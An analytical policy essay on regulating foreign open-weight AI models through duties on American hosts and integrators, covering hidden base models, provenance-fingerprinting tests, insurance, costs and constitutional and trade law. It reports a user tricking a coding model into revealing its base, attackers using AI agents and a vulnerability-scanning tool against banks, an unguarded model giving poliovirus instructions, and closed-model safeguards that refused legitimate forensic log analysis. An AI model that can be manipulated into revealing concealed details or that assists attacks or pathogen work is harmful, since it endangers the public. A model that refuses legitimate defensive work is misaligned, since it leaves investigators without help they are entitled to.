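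The same paper argues that restricting access pushes use into places that nobody can audit. It cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. So some employees evade bans, but the survey doesn't measure how many, since a leader could answer yes because of a single employee. Importer duties should drive away fewer users than a ban. An insurer that uses a hosted model, for example, has little reason to leave just because the host now tests its models, unless testing raises the price a lot or leads the host to drop the model.

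### Products that do not name the model

Hosts usually advertise their models by name, because customers choose them that way. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reports that the American chipmaker Cerebras planned to promote Zhipu's GLM-4.6 as a primary model. Integrators sell a finished tool and may prefer not to name the model inside it.

Cursor admitted in March 2026 that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but suspicions about such tools were older. In October 2025, Cursor released its first Composer model on the same day that Windsurf, a rival tool owned by Cognition, released SWE-1.5. Cognition's announcement, *SWE 1.5*, mentions only "a leading open-source base model". Willison, in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, noted that neither company seemed willing to share details of its base model.

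Users themselves looked for clues to the origins of Composer and SWE-1.5. According to Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*, Composer switched its internal reasoning to Chinese during one session and divides text into tokens as DeepSeek's models do, and a developer reportedly tricked SWE-1.5 into naming GLM as its base. These clues are suggestive, but models often misstate who made them, and anyone can reuse DeepSeek's way of dividing text.

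Even when a product's base model is confirmed, it may account for only part of the final product. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model. If that figure is accurate, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had. The European Commission would treat Cursor as the provider of a new model at one-third of Moonshot's computing, so Cursor used about nine times the threshold. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* argues that other toolmakers face the same choice, because the best open models with permissive licences come disproportionately from Chinese labs.

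A model's apparent country of origin can also be misleading. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) presented Rakuten AI 3.0, developed in a government-backed project, as Japan's largest high-performance AI model and published the weights free on Hugging Face. According to Coinlive, a minor news site, users found the entry "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file, and the model's size matched DeepSeek V3. Coinlive also reports that Rakuten had said only that it built on the work of the open-source community. KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) called the model a rebrand. The file shows that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design, so Rakuten very likely also started from DeepSeek's weights.

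A hospital that had decided to avoid Chinese models might well have chosen this one. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from the network company Cisco, whose researchers found that country-of-origin labels can hide which models a product descends from and what behaviour it has inherited.

Outsiders discovered which base models Cursor and Rakuten had used because both companies had left the model's name where users could find it. A company determined to hide the name would have removed it, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common careful concealment is.

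### What a test of origin can show

Researchers have developed tests that try to identify a model's origin from its behaviour or internal calculations, much as customs laboratories use isotopes to trace cotton. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a suspect model comes from a known base model, through further training or compression, or was trained independently. An inspector who can demand the weights has much more to examine than one who sees only a product's text output.

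*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models' internal calculations. It asks each model the same 250 questions, records the words that the model's late layers favour, and divides the number of words on both models' lists by the number on at least one list. Two models that each favoured ten words and shared five would score 5/15, or 0.33.

Models with no documented relationship scored 0.22, and models retrained from a shared base scored 0.39. Independently trained models scored even higher, at 0.48, if their developers had used identical data. Correcting for vocabulary narrows the gap, but the models trained on identical data still score 0.35 against 0.33 for those with a shared base. A high score may therefore reflect shared data rather than a shared base.

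Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base of five models that developers had trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The documented base ranked first once and second four times, for an average rank of 1.8. An inspector who named the top-ranked model as the base would have been wrong in four of these cases. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reporting a set of possible sources instead of a single best match, which would suit an authority that can then ask the company for its records.

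Compression does not hide a model well. In *TokenPrint*, copies stored at 8 bits per weight scored 0.92 against the original, and 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85. But two different models scored as high as 0.81 against each other, so an inspector has little margin for error with 4-bit copies.

Testing a model from outside is harder. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that comparing two models' outputs for similarity is not always reliable, and that retraining often destroys watermarks. *Stemma* (2026) explains that many outside tests depend on a model's exact wording, which shifts when a company changes its instructions or retrains it. Its method instead sorts answers into a fixed set of choices and checks whether the suspect model inherited the source model's pattern of choices. This separated related from unrelated models more consistently than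 earlier methods, across several model families and kinds of adaptation.

Even a good test would wrongly flag many products if most contained no undeclared foreign model. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 products, of which 100 contain one. If the test catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900, then 45 of the 135 flagged products will be false positives. A flag would therefore justify demanding records, but not imposing a penalty. The records may be better evidence anyway, because a supplier can know which model it provides, as Fireworks did when it supplied Kimi K2.5 to Cursor. No test can detect a model that someone runs privately, because nobody else can query it.

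### Four harms by four routes

The table applies this to K3 in the United States. It shows whether duties on American hosts and integrators would have an effect on each kind of harm.

| Harm | American host | Product with K3 inside | Self-hosting | Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or insecure output hurts a customer | Yes: the host can test, warn and withdraw | Yes, if the authorities know which model is inside | Only if the duty covers firms that run a model for themselves | No, unless an American firm resells the service |
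| Data breach at a host | Yes: the host controls the servers | Yes, for the integrator and its host | No: there is no host | No: the host is Moonshot, abroad |
| Deliberate misuse by a paying customer | Partly: identity checks, logs, suspension | Partly: the integrator can limit what the product does | No: nobody sells access | No: only Moonshot can suspend the account |
| Deliberate misuse by someone running the model privately | No: the user needs no host | No: the user needs no product | No: there is no supplier to penalise | No: the user needs no service |

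The duties have a clear effect in only four cells of the table, but most businesses probably fall in those cells, because the easiest ways to get K3 are through a host or in a finished product. The duties add less protection against data breaches than the table implies, because many breaches have nothing to do with where a model came from, and a host should secure its customers' data whichever model it runs.

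An attack from abroad falls outside the table. In October 2026, intruders using AI agents broke into South Korean financial firms. By the middle of the month, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to Park (2026), *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker may have been one Chinese-speaking person with a financial motive. Lee (2026), *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker mainly used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to run ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically searches for security weaknesses.

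If the attacker was in China, a Korean duty on Korean hosts would have made no difference. The attacker also did not rely only on open-weight models, and used Grok 4.6, an American model, in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. In one of those sessions, CrowdStrike found a possible clue to the attacker's identity in a request for help with a résumé that named a university and a town in Guangdong, though the details may be false. Better defences would have worked whichever models the attacker used and wherever they were hosted. Park reports that regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed.

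### How much harm could the duties prevent?

A simple calculation shows why the same duty can work well for one kind of harm and badly for another:

share of harm prevented = share passing through reachable firms × share those firms would stop.

Nobody has measured how much ordinary commercial harm or deliberate misuse passes through firms that the authorities can reach, so all the figures here are illustrative. Suppose 80 per cent of ordinary commercial harm does, and those firms would stop half of it. The duties would then prevent 40 per cent of that harm. Suppose only 20 per cent of deliberate misuse passes through reachable firms, because people with something to hide avoid them. If the firms stopped half of that, the duties would prevent 10 per cent of deliberate misuse.

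| Assumptions | Passes through reachable firms | Those firms stop | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial harm, starting case | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Commercial harm, better testing | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Commercial harm, half of it in undisclosed products | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Misuse, starting case | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Misuse, firms stop everything they see | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Misuse, more attackers depend on hosts | 50% | 50% | 25% |

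Even perfect screening can prevent only the misuse that passes through the firms that screen. From the starting cases, making firms 10 percentage points better at stopping harm prevents 8 points more commercial harm but only 2 points more misuse. Reaching 10 points more of either kind of harm prevents 5 points more of it. An authority worried about faulty products should therefore improve the checks, and one worried about criminals should try to reach more of the places where they can get and run a model.

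The calculation also assumes that people turned away by a host give up. If 60 per cent of the misuse that hosts block happens elsewhere instead, the 10 per cent falls to 4 per cent. Commercial harm does not move elsewhere in this way, because an insurer whose host has fixed a fault does not want a model that still has it.

### Would a rule bind only the law-abiding?

Critics argue that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad could still download the files. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who writes that published weights are "shared globally in minutes".

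MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants models to pass safety tests and would ban those that fail. He defends such a ban by noting that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people disobey. He argues that people would need a repository like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon to get or run a banned model, and that American law can reach both. A model available only underground would also be unattractive to ordinary companies.

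Peng is right that nobody can recall the copies, but a criminal with K3's weights still needs expensive chips, or somebody to rent them from, to run the model. His argument is therefore stronger for small models that run on a laptop than for the largest ones.

A ban that reached repositories and clouds would end most commercial use, as MacCarthy argues, because a bank or an insurer will not build its software on a file from a criminal forum. But he goes too far in suggesting that everyone needs those services, since ModelScope in China also has K3 and some users own enough hardware to run it. His comparison with the dark web also weakens his case, because ordinary shoppers avoid its trade in stolen card numbers but people who want to commit fraud can still buy them there.

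He concedes that foreign facilities, companies and customers are the real gap, and proposes cooperating with China to close it. He thinks Washington would have more leverage in those talks if every model had to meet American safety rules before entering the market. That leverage would depend on how much Chinese developers value American customers, as it did with Taishan's drywall.

Another answer is to place duties on whoever controls each stage instead of relying on blocking. The founder of the web software Drupal takes this view in *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es. He would have distributors check where files came from and product builders limit what a model may do. He would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and if blocking would reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country or channel. Importer duties begin after an open-weight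 model's release, which he writes could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

### Why a few determined users matter most

Preventing 10 per cent of the harm from fraud is worthwhile, because each fraud a host stops spares a victim. An engineered pandemic is different, because a single success could kill enormous numbers of people. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model gave instructions. MacCarthy does not report whether they would have worked, and carrying out such steps in a laboratory is much harder than knowing them.

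Suppose that 100 people would try to cause such a disaster with a model's help, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If importer duties stopped 10 of them, the chance would fall only to about 60 per cent. The duties would have to stop 90 of them to bring it below 10 per cent.

Even this is too favourable to the duties, because it treats all 100 people as alike. Hosts would mostly stop the careless ones, who sign up under their own names and ask blunt questions. The rest would include people with the money to run a model privately and the patience to prepare, whose chance of success is probably well above average.

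Casual attackers do matter for lesser crimes, and AI is adding to their number. After the bank attacks, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people could now use AI to hack easily "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Such people are more likely to use whatever service is convenient, so hosts that check identities and keep logs could stop some of them. These checks become less effective as tools like ARTEX do more of the setup and the models that can operate them fit on cheaper machines.

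## What would it cost, and would it be lawful?

Importer duties would cost money even where they prevented no harm, and companies that use foreign models for ordinary work would pay most of that cost. The amount depends on how much cheaper those models are than the alternatives and on whether an insurer will share the risk.

### How much cheaper are the models?

Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), from a company that sells billing software, lists developers' own prices on 25 November 2026. It still marks the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro as announced but not released, although TechNode reported on 5 November that Moonshot had released them. The last column below shows the monthly bill for a customer that sends a model 30 million tokens and gets 30 million back.

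| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,440 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $540 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $360 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open since November | $2.00 | $10.00 | $360 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | Open | $1.32 | $3.96 | $158 |
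| Mistral Large 4 (French) | Open | $0.70 | $2.10 | $84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | Open | $0.66 | $1.98 | $79 |

A buyer who chose DeepSeek V4 Pro over the mid-priced American models would save more than half, but one who chose Kimi K3.1 Pro would save nothing at list price. List prices are also an imperfect guide to cost, because some models use more tokens than others to do the same job. K3 reasons at length on every request, which made comparable tasks 50 to 70 per cent more expensive than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, despite similar list prices.

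The saving can matter a lot to a small company. By mid-2026, Lindy.ai, a San Francisco startup that sells AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of more than two dozen employees. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, said moving to DeepSeek V4 cut the cost of running the company's models to a tenth. DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 9 per cent in January to 18 per cent in June. Suhail Doshi, another founder, predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". That is a lobbyist's estimate, and some of those companies could presumably switch to Mistral or a mid-priced American model.

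The cost of testing matters much more to small hosts than to large ones. Suppose again that a good testing programme costs $500,000 for each model. A customer with the monthly workload in the table saves $2,400 to $3,400 a year by using DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of GPT-6.2 Sol. Testing would cost each customer $250 if the host had 2,000 of them, leaving most of the saving, but $5,000 if it had only 100, which is more than they save in a year. Moonshot releases a new model every one to three months, so fully testing each one would cost a host $2 million to $6 million a year for that developer alone.

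Dropping a model is easy for some products and slow for others, as DoorDash's estimates showed. Customers of Moonshot's own service already have to move regularly, since the company plans to retire its whole K2 series by the end of December. Some suppliers have already had to drop Chinese models for legal reasons. Li reports that on 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and related third-party services from their systems. China could also cut off the supply. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering restricting exports of new open-weight models.

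### When nobody will insure the risk

Liability is harder to budget for than testing. Suppose a host makes $1 million a year from K3, but a hidden fault could cost it $50 million in damages. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $50,000 and the host should keep selling K3. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $2.5 million and it should stop. The host cannot learn from current tests which chance is closer to the truth.

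A cautious host with a lot to lose may therefore drop the model, though no official has banned it. A host with few assets may keep offering it, because it can lose only what it has, as Shavell showed. The rule could then drive out the hosts best able to test a model and compensate victims.

Insurance normally turns this sort of uncertainty into a yearly premium, but many American insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. Three standard exclusions are available from Verisk, whose ISO unit writes policy wording that many insurers use. Carrier Management (2026) describes what each removes:

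- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising from generative AI under a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

If the Denver company's policy contained the first or last of these, its insurer could refuse to pay for the Cleveland patient's nerve damage.

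According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. Approval allows insurers to use the exclusions but does not require it, and Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Existing policies that do not mention AI may still cover AI damage.

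There is a small specialist market for AI cover. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that some insurers concentrate on declining accuracy and others on false output or deepfakes. The comparison relies on what insurers say publicly, so the paper treats it as an upper limit on the cover actually available.

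Leung and colleagues think the clearest new problem for insurers is that many companies depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year, and it would pay more than $20 million in fewer than two years in a thousand. If all the companies run K3 and one fault hits them all, the average payout is still $10 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion, which few insurers could survive. A host of K3 is also hard to insure because it controls the servers but did not build the model. CSIS notes that insurers find it much harder to cover firms that depend on a model they cannot inspect.

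CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Its best example is the 2012 American and European sanctions that cut tankers carrying Iranian crude off from liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports require. Iran's exports fell sharply. No law requires an AI host to be insured, though business customers often demand proof of cover from suppliers. The largest companies can also manage without insurance, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. So liability that insurers cannot measure would act as a ban mainly on medium-sized hosts and integrators.

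The insurance exclusions apply to American models too, and American developers limit their liability to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap it at twelve months of fees, according to a study CSIS cites. The advantage of an American model for an integrator is that the victim can sue the developer directly, and the developer has money.

### Who would gain?

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Fireworks, Replit, Cognition and DoorDash.

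The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give startups and researchers more access to computing, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. It says the law should target unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It does not mention China, so a company could sign it without defending Kimi K3.

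The Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for startups, did defend foreign models in a separate letter. It asked the White House for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The letter's 179 signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator.

Anthropic signed neither. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He added that banning their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (Anthropic (2026)). He wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, particularly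 in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but a vaccine campaign takes years.

Critics suspect the closed labs of wanting protection from cheaper rivals. Doshi said a ban would be "great for Anthropic". The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs, but OpenAI later signed the industry letter and Anthropic has denied wanting a ban. Companies that oppose curbs have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Replit wants cheap models to build on, as Forlini points out.

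Closed labs would gain from costly importer duties whatever their motives, because some customers would switch to them. Customers who never use a Chinese model could also end up paying more. Solvimon reports that after K3's release, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for one model and priced a new version of another 20 per cent below its predecessor, and that OpenAI also cut prices. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that K3 put pressure on them.

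Supporters of safety rules answer that the same rules should apply to domestic and foreign models. Just Security's opinion piece argues that tests good enough for American models are good enough for Chinese ones, and that using safety to exclude only Chinese models is protectionism. It proposes sending accusations of copying to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports, rather than treating them as a national security matter. Anthropic's proposed tests would also apply regardless of a model's country of origin, so the two sides disagree less about testing than about distillation.

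Equal duties would still cost more for some models than for others. OpenAI can test a closed model once and spread the cost over all its customers, but each company hosting K3 would have to run its own test, and K3's customers would pay for it, unless the government ran a shared one.

### What defenders could lose

The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that restrictions could harm security. An AI system's actions inside the company's network left a log of more than 17,000 events. The safeguards on closed models blocked analysis of the log because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to do in hours what would usually take days. The model ran on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left them.

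Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack, and adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The case shows the value of an open-weight model, whether or not it comes from China. Closed labs could also reduce the problem by giving trusted investigators versions with fewer safeguards. Uren reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already give leading security firms access to advanced models for finding flaws. A company without such an arrangement has to ask for one during an attack.

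Importer duties would not have stopped Hugging Face, because it ran the model itself. They could hurt a smaller company that rents access from a host if the host, fearing liability, filtered requests as strictly as the closed labs did. A duty to filter would therefore need an exception for customers whose identity and purpose the host has checked.

Open weights also protect users against a sudden loss of access. When Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge, but warn that this hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume.

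### Is a model protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot probably could not rely on it. But American hosts, repositories and users could, and in 1965 the court recognised a right to receive publications from abroad.

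The best argument that the First Amendment protects model weights compares them to source code. In 2000 a federal appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers likewise publish and study weights. A rule requiring official approval before anyone could post them would resemble a licensing requirement for publishing, which American courts almost never allow.

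Hosts could also cite *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, reasoning that booksellers would sell only what they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. A host liable for every fault in a model it cannot fully inspect has a similar reason to drop the model.

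The best argument against protecting a model as speech is that it performs tasks. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights as text, and hosts charge for running them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A duty to test whether a model resists hijacking also targets what the model does. In the Character.AI case, the Florida judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

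In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. That reasoning fits Moonshot's own service much better than a copy of K3 on an American server, which doesn't have to send any data to China.

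A test for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which one proposed American standard includes, would be the easiest to challenge in court because it would judge a model by the opinions it expresses. Ordinary security tests would be much easier to defend. No court has decided whether publishing weights, or running them as a host, is speech.

### The exemption for informational materials

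The Commerce Department's supply-chain programme is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress later added an exemption that bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import of information or informational materials in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

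In 2020 two federal judges blocked the department's restrictions on TikTok, partly because this exemption protected the videos and messages that the app carried for its users. A host could argue that the exemption applies even more clearly to K3, since Moonshot finished and published the file before any American dealt with it. The exemption's ban on indirect regulation could also apply to an order that allowed hosting only with a guarantee, like the one the White House considered in 2025.

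The government would answer that K3 is a working program and that the exemption exists to protect the exchange of ideas. If every digital file were exempt, the president could not keep out malicious software either. The department banned Kaspersky's antivirus program under the same act. The government could also argue that an order to a host regulates a computing business in the United States, not the import of a file. No court has ruled on model weights.

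The exemption limits only what the president can do under the emergency act. Congress can pass a separate statute, as it did for TikTok in 2024, and the exemption would not affect lawsuits under the AI LEAD Act or state law.

### Equal treatment in trade agreements

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on goods, a country may not treat imported products worse than similar domestic ones once they have entered its market. The agreement on services has a similar rule, but only for the sectors each country has opened. Members have never settled whether software delivered over the internet is a good or a service, so it is unclear which rule would cover a downloaded model.

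China's strongest argument would be that an American host owes extra duties when it runs K3 but not when it runs a comparable American model, which pushes customers towards the American one. That would be hard to deny if the rule named Chinese developers. Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act is easier to defend because it depends on whether a court can reach the developer and whether the developer can pay, so it would also apply if the developer were a bankrupt company in Texas. But WTO judges look at a rule's effect on competition as well as its wording, and most developers beyond the reach of American courts are foreign.

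The United States would also invoke the agreements' exceptions for essential security, and it maintains that each country decides for itself when they apply. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019. But the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. China could therefore win before a panel without American law changing. It could still retaliate, and that may constrain the United States more in practice.

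The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars the three countries from discriminating against each other's digital products, so a duty on every foreign model could violate it even if a duty on only Chinese models did not.

### Does a host sell a product or a service?

American law generally applies strict liability to products, while a customer harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. A host will argue that it sells a service, because its customers pay for computing and never receive the model. British law mostly treats AI as a service, according to research that CSIS cites, so an injured claimant must prove negligence. The EU's new directive partly settles the question by counting online software as a product.

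An American claimant can reply that the host sells the same standardised thing to everyone, as a manufacturer does. Many American courts treat electricity as a product once it passes the customer's meter, although nobody can hold or return it, and a host meters tokens in much the same way.

The customer's use of the model may also matter. In 1991 a federal appeal court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for a mushroom guide whose readers had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms, because the claim concerned the ideas in the book. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other decisions had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. On that reasoning, K3 is more likely to count as a product when it runs a hospital's calendar than when it answers a question about mushrooms.

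An argument that helps the government or a host in one case may hurt it in another. If officials persuade a court that K3 is a machine and not information, victims can cite the ruling to argue that K3 is a product. A host that defends K3 as published information will struggle to argue in a later case that it only rents out computing power. American courts have not yet decided whether a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model sells a product.
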